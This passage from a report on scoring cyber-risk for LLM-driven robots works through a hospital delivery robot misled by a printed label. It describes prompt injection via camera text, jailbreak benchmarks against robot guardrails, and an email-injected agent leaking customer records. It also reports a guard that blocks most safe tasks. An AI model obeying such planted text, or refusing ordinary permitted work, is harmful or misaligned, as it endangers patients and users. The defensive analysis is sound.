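The final addition is an "objectivity index", the average of four scores between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, their impartiality, their use of measurable tools and review by others. Analysts plot each attack path by impact, feasibility and objectivity. The experts in the demonstration scored only 0.5 for impartiality because they worked for vehicle manufacturers.

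The demonstration covers the main driving computer of a planned level 4 vehicle for public transport. A threat-modelling tool produced 550 threats, which the researchers filtered and grouped into 40 scenarios. They analysed two of these in detail. The demonstration shows that a team can carry out the method, but not that the scores are more accurate. People from the project said they found the plot useful. Benyahya and colleagues acknowledge that most of the process still relies on experts.

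Two of the additions could mislead the hospital. The plot gives priority to threats with high objectivity, so a new and poorly understood attack would look less urgent than a familiar one, even though uncertainty about a dangerous attack is a reason to investigate it sooner. The automation level also counts towards every attack path, including the theft of travel data, which an operator can't prevent by stopping the vehicle.

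Still, the idea could be useful outside cars. Benyahya and colleagues suggest replacing the automation level with a factor suited to each field, such as a medical one in healthcare. For the delivery robot, that factor might be whether a member of staff is near enough to press the stop button.

### Where human control belongs in the score

TARA 2.0 includes human control in the feasibility rating, but other methods put it elsewhere. TARA+, an earlier method for cars that still need a driver as a fallback, includes it in the impact rating, as Merola and colleagues did in their headlamp example. EVITA includes the driver's control in its risk rating, and RACE, SARA and VeRA list human or vehicle control among their risk metrics. Most methods leave it out, and only four of the 19 in the main comparison of the 2023 review by Benyahya and colleagues include it.

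A practical reason to include control, meaning the chance of avoiding harm, in the impact rating is that it brings the rating closer to the harm the team expects without adding a column. Almost any moving machine could kill somebody in the worst case, so a team that ignores control may rate every movement threat as severe, and the matrix would then no longer help it choose between them.

An attacker can choose when to act, so an attack shouldn't be rated as less harmful just because people are rarely in the machine's way. Safety engineers make that kind of allowance for random faults, since an accident in a corridor that is empty nine-tenths of the time is less likely to injure someone. But an attacker who wants to hurt a patient can wait for visiting hours, or until a nurse who might intervene has left.

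Combining the severity and likelihood of harm in one number also makes it hard to tell them apart. A "major" rating could describe a likely broken wrist or a death that staff would probably prevent. If the hospital later cut its night staff, nobody could tell from the rating alone which threats had become worse.

Counting control as part of feasibility keeps the severity of the injury visible, which is an advantage of TARA 2.0. It also fits an attack that fails if an operator notices it in time. But it mixes the attacker's effort with the defender's reactions. A nurse beside the robot doesn't make a malicious label harder to print, and once the robot is moving towards a patient, the attack on the planning model has already worked.

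Keeping control separate avoids both problems, but it requires another judgement and a rule for combining that judgement with the rest. A separate column can still be too crude. Benyahya and colleagues point out that VeRA gives automation levels 3, 4 and 5 the same value, even though a level 3 car has a driver to fall back on. They expect a risk that is low at level 3 to be high at level 4 and higher still at level 5. They argue this rather than measure it. It seems plausible for attacks a driver could notice and correct, although a driver whom the car's assistant has just distracted may be little help.

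The choice can change the risk value for the label attack. Suppose a nurse walks beside the robot during the day, and the robot travels alone at night. The first row below averages severity and controllability. Severity is 3 for the injury, and controllability is 1 when the nurse is present and 3 when she is absent. An average of 2 is treated as major. The second row adds as many as 3 points to the standard's feasibility total when someone can intervene.

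| Where the team puts human control | With the nurse | Alone at night |
|---|---|---|
| In impact | Major impact: risk 4 | Severe impact: risk 5 |
| In feasibility | 8 points, high: risk 5 | 5 points, high: risk 5 |
| In a separate column | Risk 5, with someone to stop the robot | Risk 5, with nobody to stop it |

Including control in feasibility makes no difference here because the attack is so easy. Including it in impact lowers the rating because a nurse could step in, even though the nurse may not be watching. The separate column seems safest, provided the team lets it lower a threat's priority only after checking that the nurse can reach the button in time, that the button works even when the planning model is compromised, and that an attacker can't just wait for the night run.

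## Which controls lower the risk, and how is what remains scored?

The hospital's label attack still has a risk value of 5. A control can lower that value by making the attack harder, which reduces its feasibility, or by limiting the damage, which reduces its impact. The team looks for both kinds of control along the whole route from the parcel tray to the wheels.

### Labelling where information comes from

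Nothing in the delivery robot's design enforces the difference between a nurse's order and the text on a label. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes enforcing it outside the model. In the paper's example, an operator tells another hospital delivery robot to take a package from the pharmacy to nurse station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a notice saying that station 101 has closed and that packages should go to station 103. The notice could be malicious, out of date or true.

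In this scheme, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot, the package, the destination, the permitted actions and areas, and an expiry time. The operator checks the mission and adds a digital signature, which reveals any later change. The system also labels each piece of information with its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the robot's memory. Each part of the mission has a rule for which sources may change it. For example, the system can accept text seen by the camera as a report that a corridor is closed, but only an operator or supervisor can change the destination. Before each action, a fixed-rule program called an authorisation gate compares the model's proposal with the signed mission. If station 101 really has closed, the operator signs a new mission.

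Chepuri and Srivastava tried to mislead two language models with false instructions in camera text, audio transcripts and printed notes. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of 240 attempts, and the gate rejected all 109. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed one in 23 of 120 attempts, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The experiment involved no robot or simulator. The gate's perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the gate only has to compare a proposed destination with a signed one. It would still approve a delivery to the wrong room if the robot's estimate of its own position were wrong, and it would enforce an operator's error.

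In the hospital, this control reduces the feasibility of redirecting the robot, because a printed label can no longer change its destination. The control does not affect how fast the robot drives to the correct ward.

### Filtering suspicious instructions

A filter is meant to detect malicious text before the planning model acts on it. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of filters and other guards. They gave a simulated household robot 300 dangerous instructions, such as ones that would start a fire, and disguised them using five published attack methods. They also gave it 300 safe tasks to measure how often each guard interfered with them. OpenAI's GPT-4o planned the robot's actions in the main test. Without a guard, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm.

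Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model trained to classify unsafe content, reduced this to 20.1% when it read only the text of the instruction. It wrongly blocked 2.7% of the safe tasks and added almost no delay. It missed 15% of the attacks that an AI system had refined over several rounds, but 67% of those that described the harmful act in innocent words.

The filter did worse when it was also given the robot's camera view, with harm rising to 28.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an image full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous instruction look more innocent. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding camera images will make a filter safer.

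These attacks all came through the user's instruction, so the figures don't measure how well a filter would handle a parcel label. Innocent wording would probably be a problem there too, since a label saying that ward 6 has moved contains nothing obviously malicious. The team could credit a filter with reducing feasibility only if tests showed that attackers needed more time or skill to get past it.

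### Limiting skills and asking a person

The hospital can also restrict what a deceived model can request. Liu and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the skills it needs and checking the values it passes to them, such as a speed or a destination. The hospital can narrow these permissions further for each mission. For example, it might allow the robot to unlock its drawer once, at the named ward, and remove that permission after the delivery.

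Limits on a robot's actions mainly reduce impact, because they rule out some kinds of harm. They have to restrict effects as well as named skills, because a robot that is denied its door-opening skill can still open a door with its arm.

The system can ask a person to confirm actions that are sometimes necessary but dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava would require several supervisors to sign the riskiest ones, so that stealing one person's key isn't enough to approve them. They expect waiting for the supervisors to take longer than the cryptography. The system could instead ask only when the model is uncertain. Liu and colleagues describe a method that measures uncertainty from the model's own output, but a deceived model may be quite certain.

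If the planning model writes the confirmation request, an attacker who controls the plan may also influence how the request describes it. A nurse who reads that the robot is "taking the recommended route" can't tell that the destination has changed. The request should show the signed destination beside the proposed one, in text the model did not generate. Confirmation lowers the feasibility of an attack only to the extent that people notice the attack, so too many requests would weaken this control.

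### Checking the plan

A plan checker examines the steps the model proposes before the robot carries them out. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, does this in two stages. A second language model uses a map of the robot's surroundings to adapt general safety rules to that place. For example, a rule against blocking emergency exits might become a ban on stopping at one door. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a malicious request can't cause it to relax the rules. An ordinary program then checks each step of the proposed plan against the adapted rules and replaces the plan if it breaks one.

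The ordinary program's result is mathematically guaranteed to obey the rewritten rules. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the second model wrote the right rules or whether the map was accurate. If the map includes text from signs and labels, an attacker may still be able to reach the second model.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a wheeled robot, using attacks meant to represent the worst case. The share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans. RoboGuard did much worse in the household comparison, where 23.9% of attacks still ended in harm and tasks took 2.8 times as long. The two studies measured different outcomes, and rules that suit a wheeled robot in an office may miss the ways a household robot can poison someone or cause an electric shock. The hospital would therefore have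 to test a checker with its own rules, in its own corridors.

The household comparison also shows what stronger protection can cost.

| Guard | What it checks | Attacks ending in harm | Safe tasks wrongly blocked | Time compared with no guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None | 1.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text of the instruction | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text of the plan | 21.2% | 21.7% | About 1 |
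| EMBGuard | Text of the plan | 19.6% | 31.1% | About 1 |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
| RoboSafe | Each action, against conditions that a language model writes | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe had the best harm results, but it blocked nine out of ten safe tasks. The robot completed just 11% of safe tasks with it, compared with 65% without a guard. A guard that refuses nearly everything will also refuse most attacks. AgentSpec hardly interfered with safe work, but its fixed rules missed many of the dangers. The guards ranked in the same order when Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the trade-off doesn't seem specific to one planning model.

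Even at RoboSafe's harm rate, an attack would still be feasible for someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5.75% chance of causing harm, ten attempts would have about a 45% chance of causing harm at least once. The hospital should therefore be slow to lower a feasibility rating just because a guard stops most attacks.

### A fixed check before the motors

A deterministic safety check applies the same limits to every command without having to detect an attack, so clever wording has no effect on it.

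Eslami and Yu place such a check between the vehicle's AI agents and the conventional software that controls the car. The check's rules cover the space the car must keep around it, how sharply it may accelerate, the shape of the road and traffic law. The check can approve an agent's proposal, send it back for revision or substitute a more cautious one. It keeps no memory of earlier proposals and does no reasoning, which makes it easier to verify and harder to manipulate. Eslami and Yu would also allow an AI monitor to look for plans that make no sense in context, but it could never overrule the fixed check. If the monitor failed, the vehicle would fall back on the fixed rules. They argue for this design, but their severity scores assume the check is present and don't measure what it prevents.

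Some limits need only simple measurements. A separate device could cut power to the delivery robot's motors whenever the wheels turn too fast or push too hard. Keeping a safe distance from people is more complicated, because the permitted speed depends on how far away they are. One technique uses a control barrier function, which limits how quickly a machine may approach a boundary. If $d$ is the distance to a person and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance allowed, a simple version is

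$$h = d - d_{\min}, \qquad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $h$ is the remaining margin and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may use it up. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second. The robot may approach a stationary person at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre, and it must stop at 0.5 metres. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these functions as quick to compute and reports that researchers have added them to vision-language-action models, which may have no readable plan to check. The functions also change the robot's command as little as possible. As *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) points out, this lets the robot continue its task where a simple refusal would leave it stuck.

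Speed of response matters more here than in plan checking. A slow plan checker makes the nurse wait, whereas a slow check on a moving robot uses up space in the corridor. If the robot travels at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and then brakes at rate $a$, it stops after a distance of

$$s = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1.5 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, and it covers half of that distance during the delay. At 0.5 metres per second it needs about 0.33 metres. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest running fast geometric checks on every movement and using slower AI models only occasionally, to review whether the behaviour makes sense.

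A fixed limit on speed and force mostly reduces impact. An attacker can take over the plan just as easily, but the robot can't hit anyone as hard.

### What a motion limit misses

A command can satisfy every motion rule and still be wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava demonstrated this with eleven actions that were physically safe but outside the signed mission, such as delivering to another room or picking up a different object. A safety check alone allowed all eleven. When they added the authorisation gate, the combination blocked all eleven and still allowed seven legitimate actions. They chose the attacks specifically to pass the safety check, so the result shows that the gap exists but not how often attackers would use it. (Their breakdown by type of attack adds up to ten, not eleven.)

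A hospital robot could, for example, move gently and arrive on time but deliver a drug to the wrong ward. Chepuri and Srivastava propose letting the robot act only if one check confirms that the movement is safe and another confirms that someone authorised it.

The safety check may also rely on false sensor data. Eslami and Yu describe an attacker who falsifies the car's reports of its own speed or steering, so the check approves manoeuvres based on wrong information. In the hospital, a distance limit would fail in the same way if a laser scanner missed a patient. Limits on speed and force are harder to defeat this way because they need no information about the corridor. They can use their own wheel and motor sensors, separate from those the planning software uses, so an attacker would have to tamper with the limiter itself.

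### Stopping safely and recovering

Monitoring can catch an attack that got past the earlier controls, but the robot then needs a safe response. Stopping is usually the obvious choice for a slow robot on a flat floor, but it can be a bad one if the robot is blocking a lift that staff need to reach an emergency, and a worse one if its arm is pressing someone against a wall. Cutting a drone's motors in flight would make it crash.

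Chepuri and Srivastava would give the robot a small set of emergency actions that need no new mission: stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe place or ask for help. These actions still need conditions. Returning to a safe place is a good response to a lost radio link, but not when the robot no longer knows where it is. If the authorisation gate crashes, the robot should never run the model's commands directly.

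An attacker can disable a robot by triggering its safe stop, as researchers have done with spoken and written warnings. A more sensitive monitor could therefore reduce the risk of a collision but increase the risk of a late delivery. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring false stops, lost tasks, delay and successful recoveries alongside the number of attacks prevented. *From bits to atoms* suggests deliberately introducing faults and recording how often and how quickly the robot reaches a safe state. For the delivery robot, the test should include a fault in the lift doorway as well as one in an empty corridor.

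Recovery also means removing whatever the attacker left behind. If a label planted a false note in the robot's memory, restarting the robot could bring the attack back. Liu and colleagues call for systems that check notes before saving them, let old ones expire and can undo a poisoned entry. Of the 61 studies of defences they collected, 46 covered the commands an agent gives its machine and only two covered memory and retrieved data.

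The hospital also needs logs that an intruder can't alter without being detected. In the AuthGuard-R design, each entry includes a short code computed from the previous entry, and a copy of the latest code is kept elsewhere. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the codes no longer match.

### Signing updates

Signed updates protect the robot's software, just as signed missions protect its orders. The manufacturer signs each release, and the robot installs only releases with a valid signature. This lowers the feasibility of attacks such as loading altered software through the maintenance port, provided the attacker can't skip the signature check with a voltage glitch. A flaw in the check itself can also defeat this protection, as the weakness in Unitree's update protection shows.

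A signature shows who released the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If an attacker breaks into the manufacturer's systems before the manufacturer signs the release, every robot may accept the malicious version. Signing also doesn't cover the hospital's cloud model, because its provider can replace it without installing anything on the robot. It doesn't help with the label attack either, because all the software in that attack is genuine.

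### Scoring the delivery robot again

The team scores the residual risk using the same tables as for the original risk, but with the controls in place. It first adds an independent limiter that caps the robot's speed at 0.5 metres per second and limits how hard it can push. The limiter has its own processor and wheel sensor, and neither the hospital's server nor the maintenance port can change its settings.

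The attacker still needs only 5 points of effort, so feasibility remains high. If the limiter reduces the worst injury from life-threatening to bruising, the safety impact falls from severe to moderate. The standard's example matrix then gives a risk value of 3 instead of 5.

The drop in risk value depends on showing that bruising is the worst likely result, even for frail patients. *From bits to atoms* notes that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, lists how much force and pressure the body can tolerate. The hospital would need to check that any such values suit people who can barely stand, and test whether the robot can topple a walking frame. If a serious but survivable injury remained possible, the impact would be major and the risk value 4. If a fatal fall remained possible, the risk value would still be 5.

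The same limiter also helps against tampering through the maintenance port. The team had rated that threat as highly feasible, with a risk value of 5, using Breier and Hou's rules for repeated attacks. The limiter reduces the impact to moderate, which lowers the risk value to 3 as well. The team couldn't claim this reduction if an attacker could also reprogram the limiter through the port.

But the limiter doesn't affect where the robot goes. A label could still send one patient's medicine to another ward, where someone might give it to the wrong person. The team rates that damage as severe because the wrong drug can kill. The scenario's feasibility is high, which gives it a risk value of 5, so the threat as a whole stays at 5 even though the collision risk has fallen. If the team rated the damage as major instead, the scenario's risk value would still be 4.

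The team therefore adds signed destinations. The label can no longer redirect the robot by itself, so an attacker might instead break into the server that issues the missions. Suppose this attack takes an expert (6) up to a month (4) and requires restricted knowledge (3) and a moderate window of opportunity (4). The scores add up to 17, which is medium feasibility. With severe impact, the risk value is 4.

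The attacker might find it easier to print a notice saying that ward 6 has moved, wait for the robot to ask a nurse about it, and hope the nurse signs a new destination. That needs little more than a printer, so feasibility would still be high and the risk value 5. The hospital could block this attack by requiring the nurse to call the ward before approving a change, but the team should test whether staff do so on a busy shift.

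As the last control, a nurse scans the package and the patient's wristband at the bedside before giving any medicine. If this reliably catches misdirected drugs, the remaining damage is a delay, which the team rates as moderate for routine deliveries. Staff carry urgent medicines and samples themselves. With medium feasibility, the risk value for a wrong delivery falls to 2.

| What a malicious label could cause | No controls | Speed and force limiter | Limiter, signed destinations and bedside scan |
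|---|---|---|---|
| The robot injures a patient in the corridor | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| A patient receives someone else's medicine | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| A routine delivery arrives late | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the limiter passed its injury tests, that staff call the ward before changing a destination and that they scan every package. Without credit for the bedside scan, the wrong delivery would go back to 4. The late delivery stays at 3 because a label can still delay the robot by confusing it or making it stop and ask for help.

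The residual risk for the label attack is 3, the highest value in the last column. A hospital that acts on values of 3 or more would still have to reduce the risk further or record why it accepts that risk. The record should list the tests behind each reduction and their dates, so that if somebody later finds a way to reprogram the limiter, the team knows to put the collision risk back to 5.

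## Do other scoring schemes do better, and how far can any score be trusted?

The hospital ended with a residual risk of 3 for its label attack. Other schemes might give the same robot a 6, a percentage or a tier. These results wouldn't contradict the 3, because the schemes don't all rate the same thing. How far any score can be trusted depends on whether a second analyst would reach the same one and whether evidence from real attacks supports it.

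### Rating a threat or a weakness

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes the scheme closest to a TARA. The analyst first rates how badly the compromise of each asset would hurt the organisation: low, moderate or high. Each serious outcome then becomes the top of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the outcome into the objectives an attacker has to achieve, the techniques that would achieve them and the routes through this particular system.

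To rate a route's likelihood, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires, then judges how likely the route is to succeed against the existing controls. An objective is rated as likely as its easiest route, as in the standard's example rule, and the whole outcome is rated as likely as its hardest objective, as in EVITA. Likelihood and impact are each scored 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, then multiplied to give a risk score from 1 to 9.

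The worked example is OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE also studied, used by an imagined one-person company that runs a booking website. A customer sends a support email with hidden instructions, and the agent leaks other customers' records. The attacker has to mislead the model and get the data out, and both are highly likely, so the risk is 9. Cutting off network access for the agent's command-line tools leaves the risk at 9, because the agent can still send the records by email or hide them in the web address of an image that the owner's chat app fetches automatically. Restricting who the agent can email and cleaning the web addresses in its replies lowers the risk to 3. Misleading the model remains highly likely because the agent still has to read customers' email.

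MATRA also covers accidents, which a TARA leaves out. In one example, the owner asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the model drops the word "unpaid" and cancels paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues rate this at 6, or 3 if the agent can only read the database. All of these ratings are expert judgements about a modelled company, so the fall from 9 to 3 shows how the scheme scores a control but doesn't measure how well the control works.

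For the delivery robot, the attacker's objectives are to make the planning model follow a label and to make the wheels move dangerously. Without controls, even an unskilled visitor is highly likely to achieve both, and with high impact the risk is 9. A speed and force limiter makes the attacker unlikely to achieve the second objective. MATRA's table still gives a moderate likelihood for an easy attack against an effective control, so the risk falls to 6. The hospital would have to add injuries to the impact scale, which covers only disruption, money and reputation.

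OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) rates weaknesses in agents. AppSec Adventures' *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) described it as a draft that accounts for autonomy, tool use and unpredictable behaviour, with version 1.0 expected in 2026. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to AI Era's *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, this version takes a base score from CVSS 4.0 and adjusts it for factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use. The result ranges from 0 to 10. OWASP presents the score as one input in deciding whether to keep using an agent, limit its features or withdraw it.

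The hospital couldn't use an AIVSS score in the CVSS option of a TARA, because that option uses only the exploitability part of a CVSS score. Under its cut-offs, even a mid-range AIVSS score of 5 would count as high feasibility. A weakness may also be only one step in an attack, as with the UniPwn flaws in Unitree's robots.

### Rating a whole robot or agent

Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, rate a humanoid robot as a product. From 89 studies they collected 39 attacks and 35 defences, and their method, RISK-MAP, measures how well a robot's defences cover the attacks. Each attack $i$ gets a weight $w_i$, which is its likelihood multiplied by its impact, both between 0 and 1. Attacks that don't apply to the robot drop out. The coverage of an attack is

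$$\kappa_i = 1 - \prod_{j}\left(1 - \gamma_{ij}\,\mu_j\right)$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ is how well defence $j$ works against the attack and $\mu_j$ is how fully the robot implements that defence. The final score is the weighted average of the coverages:

$$\text{Score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i \kappa_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A high score is good here, unlike in a TARA. The small example below applies the scheme to the delivery robot, using invented inputs and only two attacks.

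| Attack | Weight | Defences | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered software on the motor controller | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Signature check at start-up (0.75 × 0.5) and tamper seals (0.5 × 0.5) | 1 − (0.625 × 0.75) = 53% |
| Bright light shone at the camera | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | Comparison with a laser scanner (0.75 × 1) | 75% |

The score is (0.40 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.75) ÷ 0.60, or about 60%. Now suppose the team remembers the label attack and gives it a likelihood of 0.9, an impact of 0.8 and no defences. The weights now total 1.32 and the score drops to 27%, although the robot hasn't changed. The 39 published attacks include hidden voice commands and patterns that fool cameras, but not written instructions that a robot reads and obeys, so a robot could earn a good score with no defence against the label attack.

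The formula also assumes that defences fail independently. If an attacker who gets past the signature check can usually get past the seals too, the coverage in the first row is closer to 38% than 53%.

Surve and colleagues scored three robots using public datasheets, official documentation and a standard deployment scenario. Digit got 79.5%, Unitree's G1 EDU 48.9% and SoftBank's Pepper 39.9%. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times, randomly varying the inputs by up to 25% (a Monte Carlo simulation), which gave margins of about 3 to 4 percentage points. This simulation, which they call validation, tests only whether small errors in the inputs would change the result much. Random errors in dozens of inputs partly cancel out, but a datasheet that exaggerates every defence would push the whole score up. Varying the inputs randomly would not reveal that exaggeration or add a missing attack.

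They also warn against ranking robots with very different abilities. A simpler robot can score higher just because it has fewer parts for an attacker to target, and the method doesn't correct for this. They recommend the method mainly for finding weak spots within one robot.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) sorts agents into three tiers that determine how much oversight they need. An assessor scores the agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, memory, data sensitivity and whether anyone can undo its actions. A single 3, or full autonomy, puts the agent in the top tier. This avoids the averaging problem in the Gemini study, where easy factors could offset a nearly impossible one. Agents in the top tier need controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

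Their example profile for physical agents totals 23 points, an average of 1.92, and falls in the top tier. Autonomy, authority to act, the scale of potential harm and irreversibility all score 3. The profile describes a typical member of a group that includes self-driving cars and surgical robots, rather than any actual machine.

The average has no effect on an agent's risk tier in this scheme. Liu, Saxena and Asthana say that it separates low from medium risk, but their rules put an agent in the low tier only if every dimension scores 1, so a single 2 rules out that tier whatever the average is. The totals can also mislead. A typical software agent that uses outside tools gets 25 points, more than the physical agent, because it scores 2 on so many dimensions.

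The delivery robot's saved notes alone would put it in the top tier, because long-term memory scores 3. It would stay there after the hospital added the limiter, the signed destinations and the bedside scan. ARC could help the hospital decide how closely to examine the robot, but it could not measure what the controls had achieved. None of the twelve dimensions rates how severe an injury is. The scale-of-harm dimension depends on how many people an agent affects, so a machine that could kill only its user would get a 1.

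| Scheme | What it rates | Scale | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TARA | A threat to one item | 1 to 5, higher is worse | Injury through a label: 5, or 3 with the limiter |
| MATRA | A harmful outcome in one deployment | 1 to 9, higher is worse | Injury through a label: 9, or 6 with the limiter |
| AIVSS | A weakness in an agent | 0 to 10, higher is worse | A separate score for each flaw |
| RISK-MAP | The defences of a robot model | 0 to 100%, higher is better | 60% or 27%, depending on which attacks the team lists |
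| ARC | A whole agent | Tiers 1 to 3, higher is worse | Tier 3 with or without controls |

No formula converts the score in one row into the score in another. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise a RISK-MAP score of 80% for a robot whose label attack has a risk value of 5 in a particular hospital.

### Would another analyst give the same score?

The hospital first gave the label attack 5 points and the maintenance port attack 21, and the two ratings differ by exactly one level on each of the five feasibility factors. An analyst who rated the label attack one level harder on every factor would give it 21 points, low feasibility and a risk value of 3. An analyst who rated the port attack one level easier on every factor would give it 5 points and a risk value of 5. Two careful analysts could therefore rank the attacks in opposite order without differing by more than one level on any factor.

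Two analysts' scores tend to differ in the same direction on all five factors when one analyst imagines the attacker as a curious visitor and the other imagines a professional.

There is some evidence that analysts differ. Breier and Hou, for example, mention varied readings of the window of opportunity. Liu, Saxena and Asthana admit that users may interpret ARC's rubric differently and get different results. Van hamme and colleagues try to limit the problem by using only three levels and recording the rating at every point in the tree. Coarse levels should make agreement easier, but analysts can still agree on a wrong rating.

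MATRA, RISK-MAP and ARC report demonstrations by their own developers, but no repeat scoring by independent teams. So there is no measured figure for how often two analysts using any of these schemes would agree. A hospital could get its own figure with little effort by having two people rate the same twenty threats separately before discussing them. The threats they disagree on would show where the definitions need work.

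Experts also differ in which attacks they think of. In their study of the automated tool DefenseWeaver, Yang and colleagues asked seven security professionals to draw attack trees for the same six systems. Some included components that the system didn't have. Others treated two cars' door controllers as nearly the same and missed an exposed debugging connection in one of them. The seventh expert's trees added nothing to the other six experts' trees, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that seven reviewers were enough. These differences are more worrying for a company that employs one analyst, because a single expert's tree can leave out attacks that a colleague would have found.

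### What the arithmetic does to the ratings

Low, moderate and high are ranks that don't specify how far apart the levels are, so the result of multiplying them depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. In MATRA, a moderate likelihood with a moderate impact scores 2 × 2 = 4, which is more than a low likelihood with a high impact, 1 × 3 = 3. If the designers had numbered the levels 1, 2 and 5, the first would still score 4 but the second would score 5. For the same reason, a risk score of 9 doesn't mean that a threat is three times as bad as one that scores 3.

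A matrix can also reverse the order of threats whose real quantities are known. Suppose a hospital applies MATRA's matrix to losses of up to £100,000 and divides both scales into equal thirds.

| Threat | Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67%, high | £34,000, moderate | 6, high risk | £22,780 |
| B | 33%, low | £100,000, high | 3, moderate risk | £33,000 |

The matrix puts A first, although B has the larger expected loss. This happens because A sits just above two of the cut-offs and B just below one. More levels would make such reversals smaller but wouldn't eliminate them. A team scoring a robot usually has no percentages to check the ranking against, so it wouldn't notice the reversal.

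A matrix also produces a lot of ties. In Yang and colleagues' analysis of 101 threats to one vehicle network, the standard's example matrix gave two threats a risk value of 5, 18 a value of 4, 17 a value of 3, 31 a value of 2 and 33 a value of 1. A company that acts on values of 3 or more would have 37 threats to address and little help in ordering them. The 17 threats with a value of 3 include nine hard attacks with severe impact and two easy ones with moderate impact. A company would probably want to look at the nine severe ones separately, which it can do only if it keeps the two ratings alongside the risk value.

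The rules for combining steps have similar problems. MATRA counts only the easiest route to each objective, so three independent routes with a 30% chance each are scored at 30%, although an attacker who tries them all succeeds about 66% of the time. The rules can also overestimate risk. If two independent objectives each have a 50% chance, the attacker achieves both only 25% of the time, but the rule uses 50%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact, and suggest looking at the full set of routes as well as the easiest one.

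These faults are a reason to distrust small differences between scores. They matter much less for an attack like the printed label. That attack is easy on every factor and could kill someone, so almost any sensible set of numbers would rank it near the top.

### Have real attacks confirmed the scores?

If feasibility ratings are accurate, attacks rated high should succeed more often than attacks rated low. The closest thing to a test of this comes from Yang and colleagues' car projects, where testers confirmed 11 attack paths. The testers chose from paths whose feasibility DefenseWeaver had rated medium or high.

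One of these unlocked a car with a keyless entry system that uses ultra-wideband radio to measure how far away the owner is. The testers interfered with the measurement while the owner stood nearby, so the car kept using the old reading after the owner walked off. They then relayed the owner's Bluetooth signal and the doors opened. The tool had rated this path's feasibility as high and its impact as severe, for a risk value of 5.

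The 11 successes don't give a success rate because the published results omit the number of failed attempts. The testers also had no reason to try low-rated paths, where a mistaken rating would be most dangerous because a company may never look at those paths again. A fairer test would include a random sample of low-rated paths and hide the ratings from the testers.

RISK-MAP has also had an unplanned check. Surve and colleagues listed unauthorised access to programming interfaces among the weaknesses of the Unitree G1 EDU. Laflamme's attacks later took over that robot model, one of them through its knowledge-upload function. The diagnosis seems to have been roughly right, but one successful attack can't confirm a score of 48.9%, because it would be just as consistent with 30% or 70%.

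The demonstrations of MATRA, RISK-MAP and ARC include no comparison with recorded incidents, and such a comparison would be hard to make. Surve and colleagues knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote. A good score can also be hard to confirm, because an owner who sees a risk value of 5 may fix the problem and prevent the attack. For now, a hospital would learn more by having testers attack its own robot and comparing the results with the ratings it gave beforehand.

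### What software can take over

DefenseWeaver automates the middle steps of a TARA. An engineer describes the system in detail and names a threat, its starting point and its target. An ordinary program finds every route between the two points and splits the routes into single-component pieces. A language model suggests attack steps for each piece, a second joins the pieces and sends back those that don't fit, and a third rates each step on the standard's five factors. The developers trained the first model on attack trees that experts had written for earlier assessments.

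To rate a chain of steps, the tool takes the highest score on each of the five factors and adds them up. This avoids counting the same expert twice, but it makes less sense for time. Two steps that take a month each take two months in total, which should score 17 points, but the tool would count only one month and give 4.

The seven experts also rated the tool's trees against their own on a scale from 1 to 4, without being told that a language model had generated some of the trees.

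| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36 minutes |

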